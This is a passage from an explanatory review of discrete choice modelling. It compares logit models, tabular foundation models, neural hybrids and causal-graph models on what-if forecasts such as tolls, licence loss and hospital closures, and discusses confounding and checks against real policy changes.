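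The forecast q already contains the effect of cost, which explains this better than the team's comparison with the ridge, because one extra coefficient cannot cancel arbitrary changes in that effect. Suppose the foundation model predicted every driver's probabilities perfectly, including the influence of habits that the formula omits. The best fit would then be α = 1 with a cost coefficient of zero, because log(q_k) alone reproduces the right probabilities. The likelihood would peak clearly at that coefficient, which is useless for predicting the effect of a toll. So even without a ridge, the fit can produce the wrong coefficient if one of the inputs is itself a forecast of the choice.

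### Accuracy on new people

The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly for people or households not in the training data. Where there are two figures, the first is for Mitra and the second is for TabPFN, which could not handle a data set as large as London's.

| Model | Swissmetro | London | Wearables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 64.8 | 71.7 | 62.8 |
| Foundation model alone | 69.8 / 72.5 | 73.8 | 67.1 / 67.0 |
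| TabFM-Logit | 70.5 / 71.6 | 73.2 | 66.1 / 66.4 |

TabFM-Logit kept most of the foundation models' advantage. On the Swissmetro data, it beat the logit model by 5.7 points with Mitra and 6.8 with TabPFN. When the team split the same data at random, so that every person in the test set also appeared in the training set, the gains were 12.6 and 11.3 points. The random split that Han and colleagues used may have inflated TasteNet-MNL's results in the same way.

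### Raising the cost by 10%

To test the models on a what-if question, the team raised the cost of one option at a time by 10% and calculated the change in its share. In four of the 14 combinations of data set, foundation model and option, the foundation model alone predicted that more people would choose the option after its cost went up. The table shows these four cases and one from Switzerland, with changes in percentage points.

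| Option that becomes more expensive | Foundation model | Logit | TabFM-Logit, q fixed | TabFM-Logit, q recalculated | Foundation model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | Mitra | −1.56 | −0.95 | −5.99 | −6.33 |
| Driving in London | Mitra | −0.29 | −0.23 | +0.01 | +0.98 |
| Wearable device 1 | Mitra | −4.78 | −3.99 | −3.92 | +2.97 |
| Wearable device 1 | TabPFN | −4.78 | −4.02 | −3.44 | +4.37 |
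| Wearable device 3 | Mitra | −3.50 | −3.06 | −2.12 | +2.60 |

The count of four is somewhat sensitive to refitting. When the team refitted Mitra, its predicted change for public transport in London switched from +0.24 to −0.06. But the errors for wearables are too large to dismiss as variation between fits. TabPFN's forecast for the first device differs from the logit model's by nine percentage points and has the opposite sign.

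*Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, an earlier workshop paper by the same team (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), suggests that foundation models fail to separate who chooses an option from why they choose it. If wealthy travellers take more expensive trips and also have strong preferences about how to travel, an option's high cost may coincide with a high probability of choosing it. The paper reports that Mitra implied a negative value of time for 40% of public transport observations and 65% of driving observations in London. This explanation suits the London data, which record real trips, but it suits the wearables survey less well because researchers normally set the prices in surveys of hypothetical choices.

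With q fixed, TabFM-Logit predicted a fall in share in all 14 cases, as the first proposition guarantees. The team also recalculated q at the higher price so that the foundation model could respond too. For Swissmetro options, this made the predicted response 2.6 to 8.3 times as large. The value of time for a typical observation moved 10% to 38% away from the logit's value, depending on the data set and the option. In one case, driving in London, the predicted share rose in eight of ten repetitions. The rise was 0.01 points on average and disappeared when the cost increased by 20% or 50%.

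The team also tried mixing the two versions of q. Giving the recalculated version a weight of only a quarter moved the typical value of time by 3% to 17%. They found no reliable rule for choosing the weight and recommend keeping q fixed.

They argue that holding q fixed matches what an analyst wants, since the price changes while the model's assessment of each person stays the same. But the foundation model calculates q partly from the price, so q is not purely an assessment of the person. When q is held fixed, the foundation model contributes only a different starting point to the predicted response. We can infer from economic theory that a rise in demand is probably wrong, but not whether the Swissmetro would lose one percentage point or six. The experiment does not settle this, because nobody observed the same people at the higher prices.

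### What the guarantee costs

With q fixed, TabFM-Logit predicted responses only 48% to 90% as large as the logit model's. The team attributes this to saturation, in which a change in cost has less effect on the probability when g makes the model more certain about a person's choice.

Saturation is a real effect, but freezing the coefficients may make it a source of error. In Cramer's simulations, a shrunken logit coefficient gave the right average response only because the shrinkage compensated for the omitted influences. TabFM-Logit restores some of those influences through q but keeps the coefficients at their shrunken values.

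Suppose the true cost coefficient is −0.2. Half the drivers prefer the tolled route by two units of utility and half prefer the alternative by the same amount, but the formula omits these preferences. A $2 toll then lowers the route's share from 50% to 45.8%. A logit model that ignores the preferences can match this fall with a cost coefficient of −0.085. If the second stage adds the preferences correctly but keeps the coefficient at −0.085, the model predicts a fall to only 48.2%. The value of time may still be right, because the time coefficient shrinks too. Fitting both components together would let the coefficients grow back, but it would also let the network distort them.

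TabFM-Logit guarantees that the value of time from the logit model is preserved, including any error in it. In the example with scenic routes, the logit estimates $30 an hour instead of $15, and TabFM-Logit keeps the $30 exactly. Better predictions from the foundation model would make the complete model more accurate without changing this number. The team says that users should treat the trade-offs as conditional on the logit's specification. The method already uses cross-fitting, one of the two parts of double machine learning, and the team suggests adding the other, an orthogonal score for the coefficients, in future work.

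Their re-test of TasteNet shows how much the choice of first-stage model could matter. TasteNet predicted more choices correctly than the logit model on all three data sets and never got the direction of a cost change wrong. On the Swissmetro survey, its median value of time was 74 francs an hour, compared with 92 for the logit model. Han and colleagues had instead found that TasteNet-MNL gave higher average values than their logit models for every mode. The results are not exactly comparable because the two teams used different formulas and summarised the values differently.

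Another re-test, *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025), found a difference in the same direction as Han and colleagues did. TasteNet-MNL gave a median of £47 an hour for car trips and £14 for public transport, compared with £40 and £12 for a logit model. But on the London trips, the TabFM-Logit team obtained lower medians than their logit model gave, with £25 instead of £39 for driving and £8 instead of £20 for public transport.

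The team notes that TasteNet could replace the logit model in the first stage, and that the second stage would then preserve each person's value of time. For public transport in London, the same mathematical guarantee would apply to a typical value of £8 an hour instead of £20.

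## What a credible answer to a what-if question requires

None of the three definitions concerns a model's answers to practical questions, so they are little help to a planner who has to choose between values of time of £8 and £20 an hour. Han and colleagues proposed instead that a model is interpretable if it gives credible answers, at the disaggregate level, to "what will happen if" and "but for" questions.

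An answer is credible if it agrees with prior knowledge, for example that people do not choose an option more often when it becomes more expensive. The source paper's other example is "non-positive values of time", which must be a slip or an unusual sign convention, since the paper criticises neural networks for producing negative values. The answer must also be "disaggregate" in two senses: it must be credible for a particular market segment, and a single trained model must produce it.

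### "What will happen if" and "but for"

"What will happen if we charge $2?" is about the effect of a change. "Would this driver have taken the other route but for the toll?" is about how a single past case would have turned out without one of its causes. Han and colleagues mention the two questions together, but the second is harder to answer.

In the two-route example, the toll lowers the tolled route's share from 50% to 40%. Would a driver who took the free route after the toll came in have taken the tolled route without it? One way to answer is to assume that the random term stands for lasting things, such as habit, and would have been the same without the toll. Of every 100 drivers, 60 now take the free route. Under this assumption, 50 of them would have taken it anyway and the toll moved the other ten, so the probability that this driver would have taken the tolled route is 10/60, or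 one in six.

Another way is to assume that the random term stands for passing things, such as a mood, and could have turned out differently. Then the driver would have had the same 50% chance as anyone else of taking the tolled route. Both assumptions lead to the same logit formula and the same 40% forecast, so data with one choice per driver cannot show which is right. Repeated choices by the same drivers could help.

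An average cannot answer a question about one driver, and it can be right even when every individual prediction is wrong. *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (Chen, 2018) gives the example of 100 pupils, half of whom attend school. If a model predicts that the 50 who stay away will attend and the other 50 won't, its attendance rate is correct but its prediction for every pupil is wrong. A government that wants to pay families to keep children in school needs to know which children would respond. Chen cites research in which 36% of dropouts had left school for non-financial reasons.

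The requirement that the answer come from a single trained model is harder to defend. If a planner averages the forecasts of 100 networks for one market segment, the average is still a forecast for that segment, and the planner could treat the collection as one model. The average may be wrong, as some of the elasticities from Singapore were, but a single network's forecast may be wrong too.

### What agreement with prior knowledge shows

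Checking a model's answers against prior knowledge at least rules out absurd ones. It would rule out the networks that predicted that driving would become more popular as it became more expensive, and the foundation models that predicted more demand after a 10% price increase. The check needs no new data, and a planner can apply it to any model.

Agreement with prior knowledge is weak evidence that an answer is right, because we usually know much less about the size of an effect than about its direction. For example, a forecast that a $2 toll will leave 49% of drivers on the route is consistent with people disliking tolls, but so is a forecast that it will leave 20%.

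Prior knowledge can also be wrong, and a model constrained to match it cannot be used to correct it. Han and colleagues accept that prior knowledge changes over time and between applications. Suppose a road's toll varies with traffic, and drivers take a high toll as a sign that the free lanes are jammed. A higher toll could then attract drivers. A model with a sign constraint, such as TasteNet-MNL, could at most estimate an effect close to zero, so the planner would not learn about this behaviour from it.

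For the same reason, a correct sign is evidence only if the model could have produced a wrong one. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* fits a logit model to trips in London and obtains a coefficient of +0.031 for time spent on trains, which implies that people slightly prefer longer rides. The paper's own model penalises positive coefficients, and its average coefficient for the same input is −0.211. The parts of a public transport journey are highly correlated in these data, so the data provide little information about rail time on its own. The penalty applies to each traveller's coefficient, and if those coefficients vary, removing the positive ones also lowers the average. The new coefficient has a plausible sign, but its size may reflect the penalty more than travellers' preferences.

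### A toll forecast that goes the wrong way

Suppose a city has equal numbers of rich and poor travellers. Driving costs the rich about $20 a trip, and 80% of them drive. It costs the poor about $10, and 40% of them drive. Within each group, a higher cost reduces driving, with a true coefficient of −0.2 per dollar.

A modeller without data on income fits a logit model with a constant and a cost coefficient. With two options, a share of P corresponds to a utility difference of ln(P / (1 − P)). The difference is 1.39 for the rich and −0.41 for the poor, so a $10 increase in cost appears to raise utility by 1.79, and the estimated cost coefficient is about +0.18 per dollar. The table shows what happens when the city adds a $2 toll to every car trip.

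| Travellers | Share driving now | True share with the toll | Forecast from cost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 80% | 73% | 85% |
| Poor | 40% | 31% | 49% |
| All | 60% | 52% | 67% |

Like the earlier model with a cost coefficient of +0.2, this one meets definitions one and two but fails definition three. It also reproduces both current shares exactly, so a test on more travellers from the same city would not reveal the problem. The error comes from confounding, because income affects both what people pay and whether they drive.

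Han and colleagues' check would catch this error because the sign is wrong, but it would miss a milder case. If only 35% of the rich drove, the estimated coefficient would be about −0.02, which has the right sign but is a tenth of the true size. The model would predict that the toll reduces driving by about one percentage point, when the true figure is about nine.

A sign constraint would not fix the original model either. If the cost coefficient cannot be positive, the best fit is zero, so the model predicts that the toll has no effect. This forecast is still wrong, even though it no longer contradicts prior knowledge.

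Adding income to the formula solves the problem if costs also vary within each income group. If every rich traveller paid $20 and every poor one paid $10, many combinations of cost and income effects would fit the data equally well, just as different combinations of a formula and a network can.

### Why people face the costs they face

In *Causal Inference in Travel Demand Modeling (and the lack thereof)*, Brathwaite and Walker (2017) focus their criticism on confounding. Travel models estimate P(Y | X), the probability of a choice Y among people who happen to have the input X. A policy question requires P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone sets X from outside. In the city above, 80% of the people who pay $20 drive. If everyone had to pay $20, only about 8% of the poor would drive, and the share of drivers in the whole population would be 44%.

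The two probabilities differ because people partly choose their own costs and travel times. Brathwaite enjoys cycling to work, so he looked for a home within three miles of it. His short cycling time is both a reason to cycle and a result of his taste for cycling. A model fitted to people like him would overestimate how many others would start cycling if their trips became shorter.

Brathwaite and Walker quote a 1973 statement by Moshe Ben-Akiva, later one of Han's co-authors, that a model remains valid under radically different conditions if it captures behaviour well. They reply that valid assumptions about behaviour are not enough and that the modeller must also consider why people faced the costs and times in the data. The city example supports them, because the forecast change is in the wrong direction even though the assumption that people respond to cost is correct.

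*Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* (2021) takes a more favourable view of theory, arguing that it gives choice models a strong basis for forecasting in new settings by supplying the causal structure between inputs and choices. It concedes that this depends on whether the theory's assumptions are reasonable in the application. It also cites the wide use of utility theory in forecasting, but this shows only that forecasters trust the theory. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (2021) argues more cautiously that observational data alone cannot fully resolve what-if questions.

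Brathwaite and Walker also explain why transport planners cannot simply borrow the usual methods of causal research. Most of those methods evaluate policies that people have already experienced, but planners often need forecasts for policies nobody has tried. Their example is a proposed bicycle lane on University Avenue in Berkeley. No data exist on its effects, so they describe the lane by how much it raises the percentage of roads with bicycle lanes between a person's home and workplace. A planner can then learn from lanes elsewhere, but only by assuming that the new lane affects people through this percentage alone. Treating a toll as $2 of extra cost similarly assumes that a dollar of toll deters drivers as much as a dollar of fuel.

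Adding some inputs to a model can increase the bias, and whether an input helps depends on what causes what. Brathwaite and Walker therefore advise modellers to draw a diagram of the causes they assume, work out what it implies about the data, and test those implications. A failed test shows that the diagram is wrong, but a diagram can pass every test and still be wrong. They also recommend using models with weaker assumptions, including machine learning, and checking models against data collected after a real change.

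### When one change causes another

A policy may change several things about a traveller at once. For example, older people who give up their driving licences may also get rid of their cars. If a planner changes only the licence in an ordinary logit model, the simulated travellers keep cars they cannot drive. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (August 2026) introduces Neural-BSL, a model that learns how personal characteristics depend on one another so that it can simulate these further changes.

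The model contains a graph of arrows between characteristics. An arrow from licence to car means car ownership depends on holding a licence. The model predicts each characteristic from a weighted sum of those with arrows pointing to it. Training adjusts the arrows, their weights and a choice model together, with penalties for unnecessary arrows and for loops. The researchers ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any that point to gender. They trained ten versions of the model together to show how uncertain the graph is.

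To simulate a policy, the model sets one characteristic to its new value and removes the arrows pointing to it. It then updates everything downstream in order and recalculates the choice probabilities. The graph does not include the choice, costs or travel times.

The researchers used the 81,086 London trips and 5,178 hypothetical choices by 863 commuters in Seoul, who chose among the bus, the subway and an on-demand transit service. Neural-BSL predicted 58.4% of choices correctly in Seoul and 74.2% in London. A logit model with the same inputs scored 58.3% and 74.0%, and an ordinary neural network did slightly better than both. The models differed much more in their forecasts for policies and other changes. The table gives changes in share, in percentage points.

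| Change | Option | Logit | Neural-BSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| London: travellers are ten years older | Driving | +0.43 | +2.69 |
| London: licence holders aged 70 or over give up their licences | Driving | −0.75 | −1.38 |
| Seoul: licence holders aged 50 or over give up their licences | Subway | −0.23 | +0.53 |
| Seoul: the on-request service cuts fares by 20% | On-request service | +9.51 | +9.79 |
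| London: public transport is free | Public transport | +0.70 | +1.84 |

The first three forecasts use the graph. In Seoul, the researchers attribute the switch from a fall to a rise in subway use to the loss of cars that follows the loss of licences. The forecasts for the two fare changes do not use the graph, so the much larger response to free transport in London comes only from Neural-BSL's more flexible treatment of how sensitivity to fares varies between people. For a toll or a fare, the learned graph would not correct any confounding. The study did not compare these forecasts with the results of a real policy, and the models are too close in accuracy to give much reason to prefer one set of forecasts.

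The causal reading of the graph assumes that the data include everything that affects two or more of the characteristics in it. The London data do not include income, which could affect both licences and car ownership. If richer people are more likely to have both, the model will overestimate how much car ownership would fall if people gave up their licences. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot claim to recover the true causes if such factors are missing.

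Data from a single point in time also cannot determine the direction of every arrow. One arrow in the London graph runs from holding a licence to having an age-based fare discount, although a licence does not affect eligibility. The researchers interpret this arrow as a statistical dependency, not a causal rule, but the simulation treats it like any other arrow. When older people in the simulation give up their licences, their trips also get shorter, and part of that change may come through the fare discounts.

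A credible answer also depends on the form of the equations. In the model, the probability of holding a licence rises steadily with age, probably in part because the data include children as young as five. The model therefore predicts that a person is more likely to hold a licence at 90 than at 80, which helps explain why it predicts so much more driving when travellers are ten years older.

Neural-BSL is also better suited to "what will happen if" questions than to "but for" questions. When it updates a continuous characteristic, such as trip distance, it keeps the person's own deviation from the prediction, but it draws a new value at random for a yes-or-no characteristic. Suppose a woman owns a car, and the model gives people like her a 60% chance of owning one. If a change upstream leaves that chance at 60%, she still loses her car in 40% of the simulations. These errors may partly cancel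 in an average over many people, but they make the answer for her unreliable.

### Forecasts checked against real changes

The most direct test of a what-if answer is to make a forecast, wait for the change and compare the forecast with the result. Daniel McFadden and colleagues did this in the 1970s for BART, the San Francisco area's rapid transit system, and the success of their forecasts helped establish logit models in transport planning. In *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, Pathak and Shi (2018) describe their study as the first since then to publish a choice model's forecasts before a reform and check them afterwards.

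The reform changed which schools families in Boston could apply to. From January 2014, a typical applicant to the earlier of the two main entry grades kept nine of the old options, lost 16 and gained three. Pathak and Shi had published forecasts from a logit model and from a version of it with randomly varying tastes. They compared these with a rule that required no estimation. It assumed that families prefer schools in a higher tier of test results and, within a tier, the school closest to home.

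The simple rule did as well as the logit models in one of the two grades. The main problem was that Pathak and Shi had wrongly forecast who would apply. When they gave the models the characteristics of the actual applicants, the logit models consistently beat the rule. Refitting them to choices made after the reform did not significantly improve their accuracy, which suggests that families' preferences had stayed much the same. A model can therefore describe choices well and still forecast poorly if the planner wrongly predicts who will be choosing.

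Chen compared theory with machine learning using data from Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families if their children attended school. The programme ran a large randomised experiment in rural communities from 1997 to 1999. Todd and Wolpin had already used the experiment to test a structural model, which describes explicitly how families make decisions. Chen trained five machine-learning models, including decision trees and random forests (collections of decision trees), and used them to forecast attendance for eight groups of children.

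All five learned models had smaller average errors than the structural model on held-out data. Their largest error in any group was 6.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the structural model, although they tended to do worse in the four middle groups. Over long simulations of family life, the structural model was more accurate. Its errors stayed within ten points, while some of the learned models were off by as much as 30, partly because they predicted incomes and pregnancies badly and the errors accumulated.

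Chen concludes that the policy did little to undermine the learned models' forecasts. But this may have been an easier test than a change unlike anything in the data, because a grant is money and family incomes already varied. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) tested, on data from new domains, models of how people choose between two lotteries, and found that economic models transferred more reliably than two popular black-box algorithms.

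Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?*, show how the result can depend on the size of the change. They studied six American hospitals closed by an earthquake, two tornadoes and Superstorm Sandy. They fitted models to patients' choices before each disaster and tested them on choices afterwards, when one option was gone. The logit model was built on the assumption that patients care about travel time, whereas the learned models could fit separate patterns for each postal area.

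Averaged over the six closures, the logit model predicted 39.6% of choices correctly, and the two best learned models predicted 46.4%. Their advantage was smaller for the patients most affected. The learned models made 24% more correct predictions than the logit model among patients with less than a 10% chance of using the closed hospital, but only 12% more among those with a chance above 30%.

The largest disruption was in Americus, Georgia, where the closed hospital had treated half the patients in its area. For people with at least a 50% chance of going there, every learned model did worse than the logit model, by 1% for the random forest and by 4% to 5% for the other leading method. A planner would most want to know about these patients, and an average over all patients would have hidden the result.

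Raval and colleagues also looked for the mix of models that best predicted choices. On held-back data from before the disasters, the best mix gave the logit model an average weight of 2%. This rose to 9% for all patients after the disasters, and to 18% for those with more than a 30% chance of using the closed hospital. In Americus, it rose from 11% to about half. Testing on held-back data was a good guide to which model would do best on average, but it understated how useful the theory-based logit model would be where the change was large.

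Even the learned models relied on some theory. They had learned each hospital's share while all the hospitals were open, so the researchers had to decide where the closed hospital's patients would go. They divided those patients among the remaining hospitals in proportion to their existing shares, as the logit formula implies.

The hospital study did not include hybrids like TasteNet-MNL, so it does not show whether combining a formula with a network would have kept the advantages of both. But it gives a practical reason to keep a formula when a policy adds an option. To forecast demand for a new hospital with the logit model, the user has to assume a value for its quality. With a random forest, the user would need an assumption for each of hundreds of patient groups in thousands of trees. A planner forecasting the use of a new subway line would face the same difficulty.
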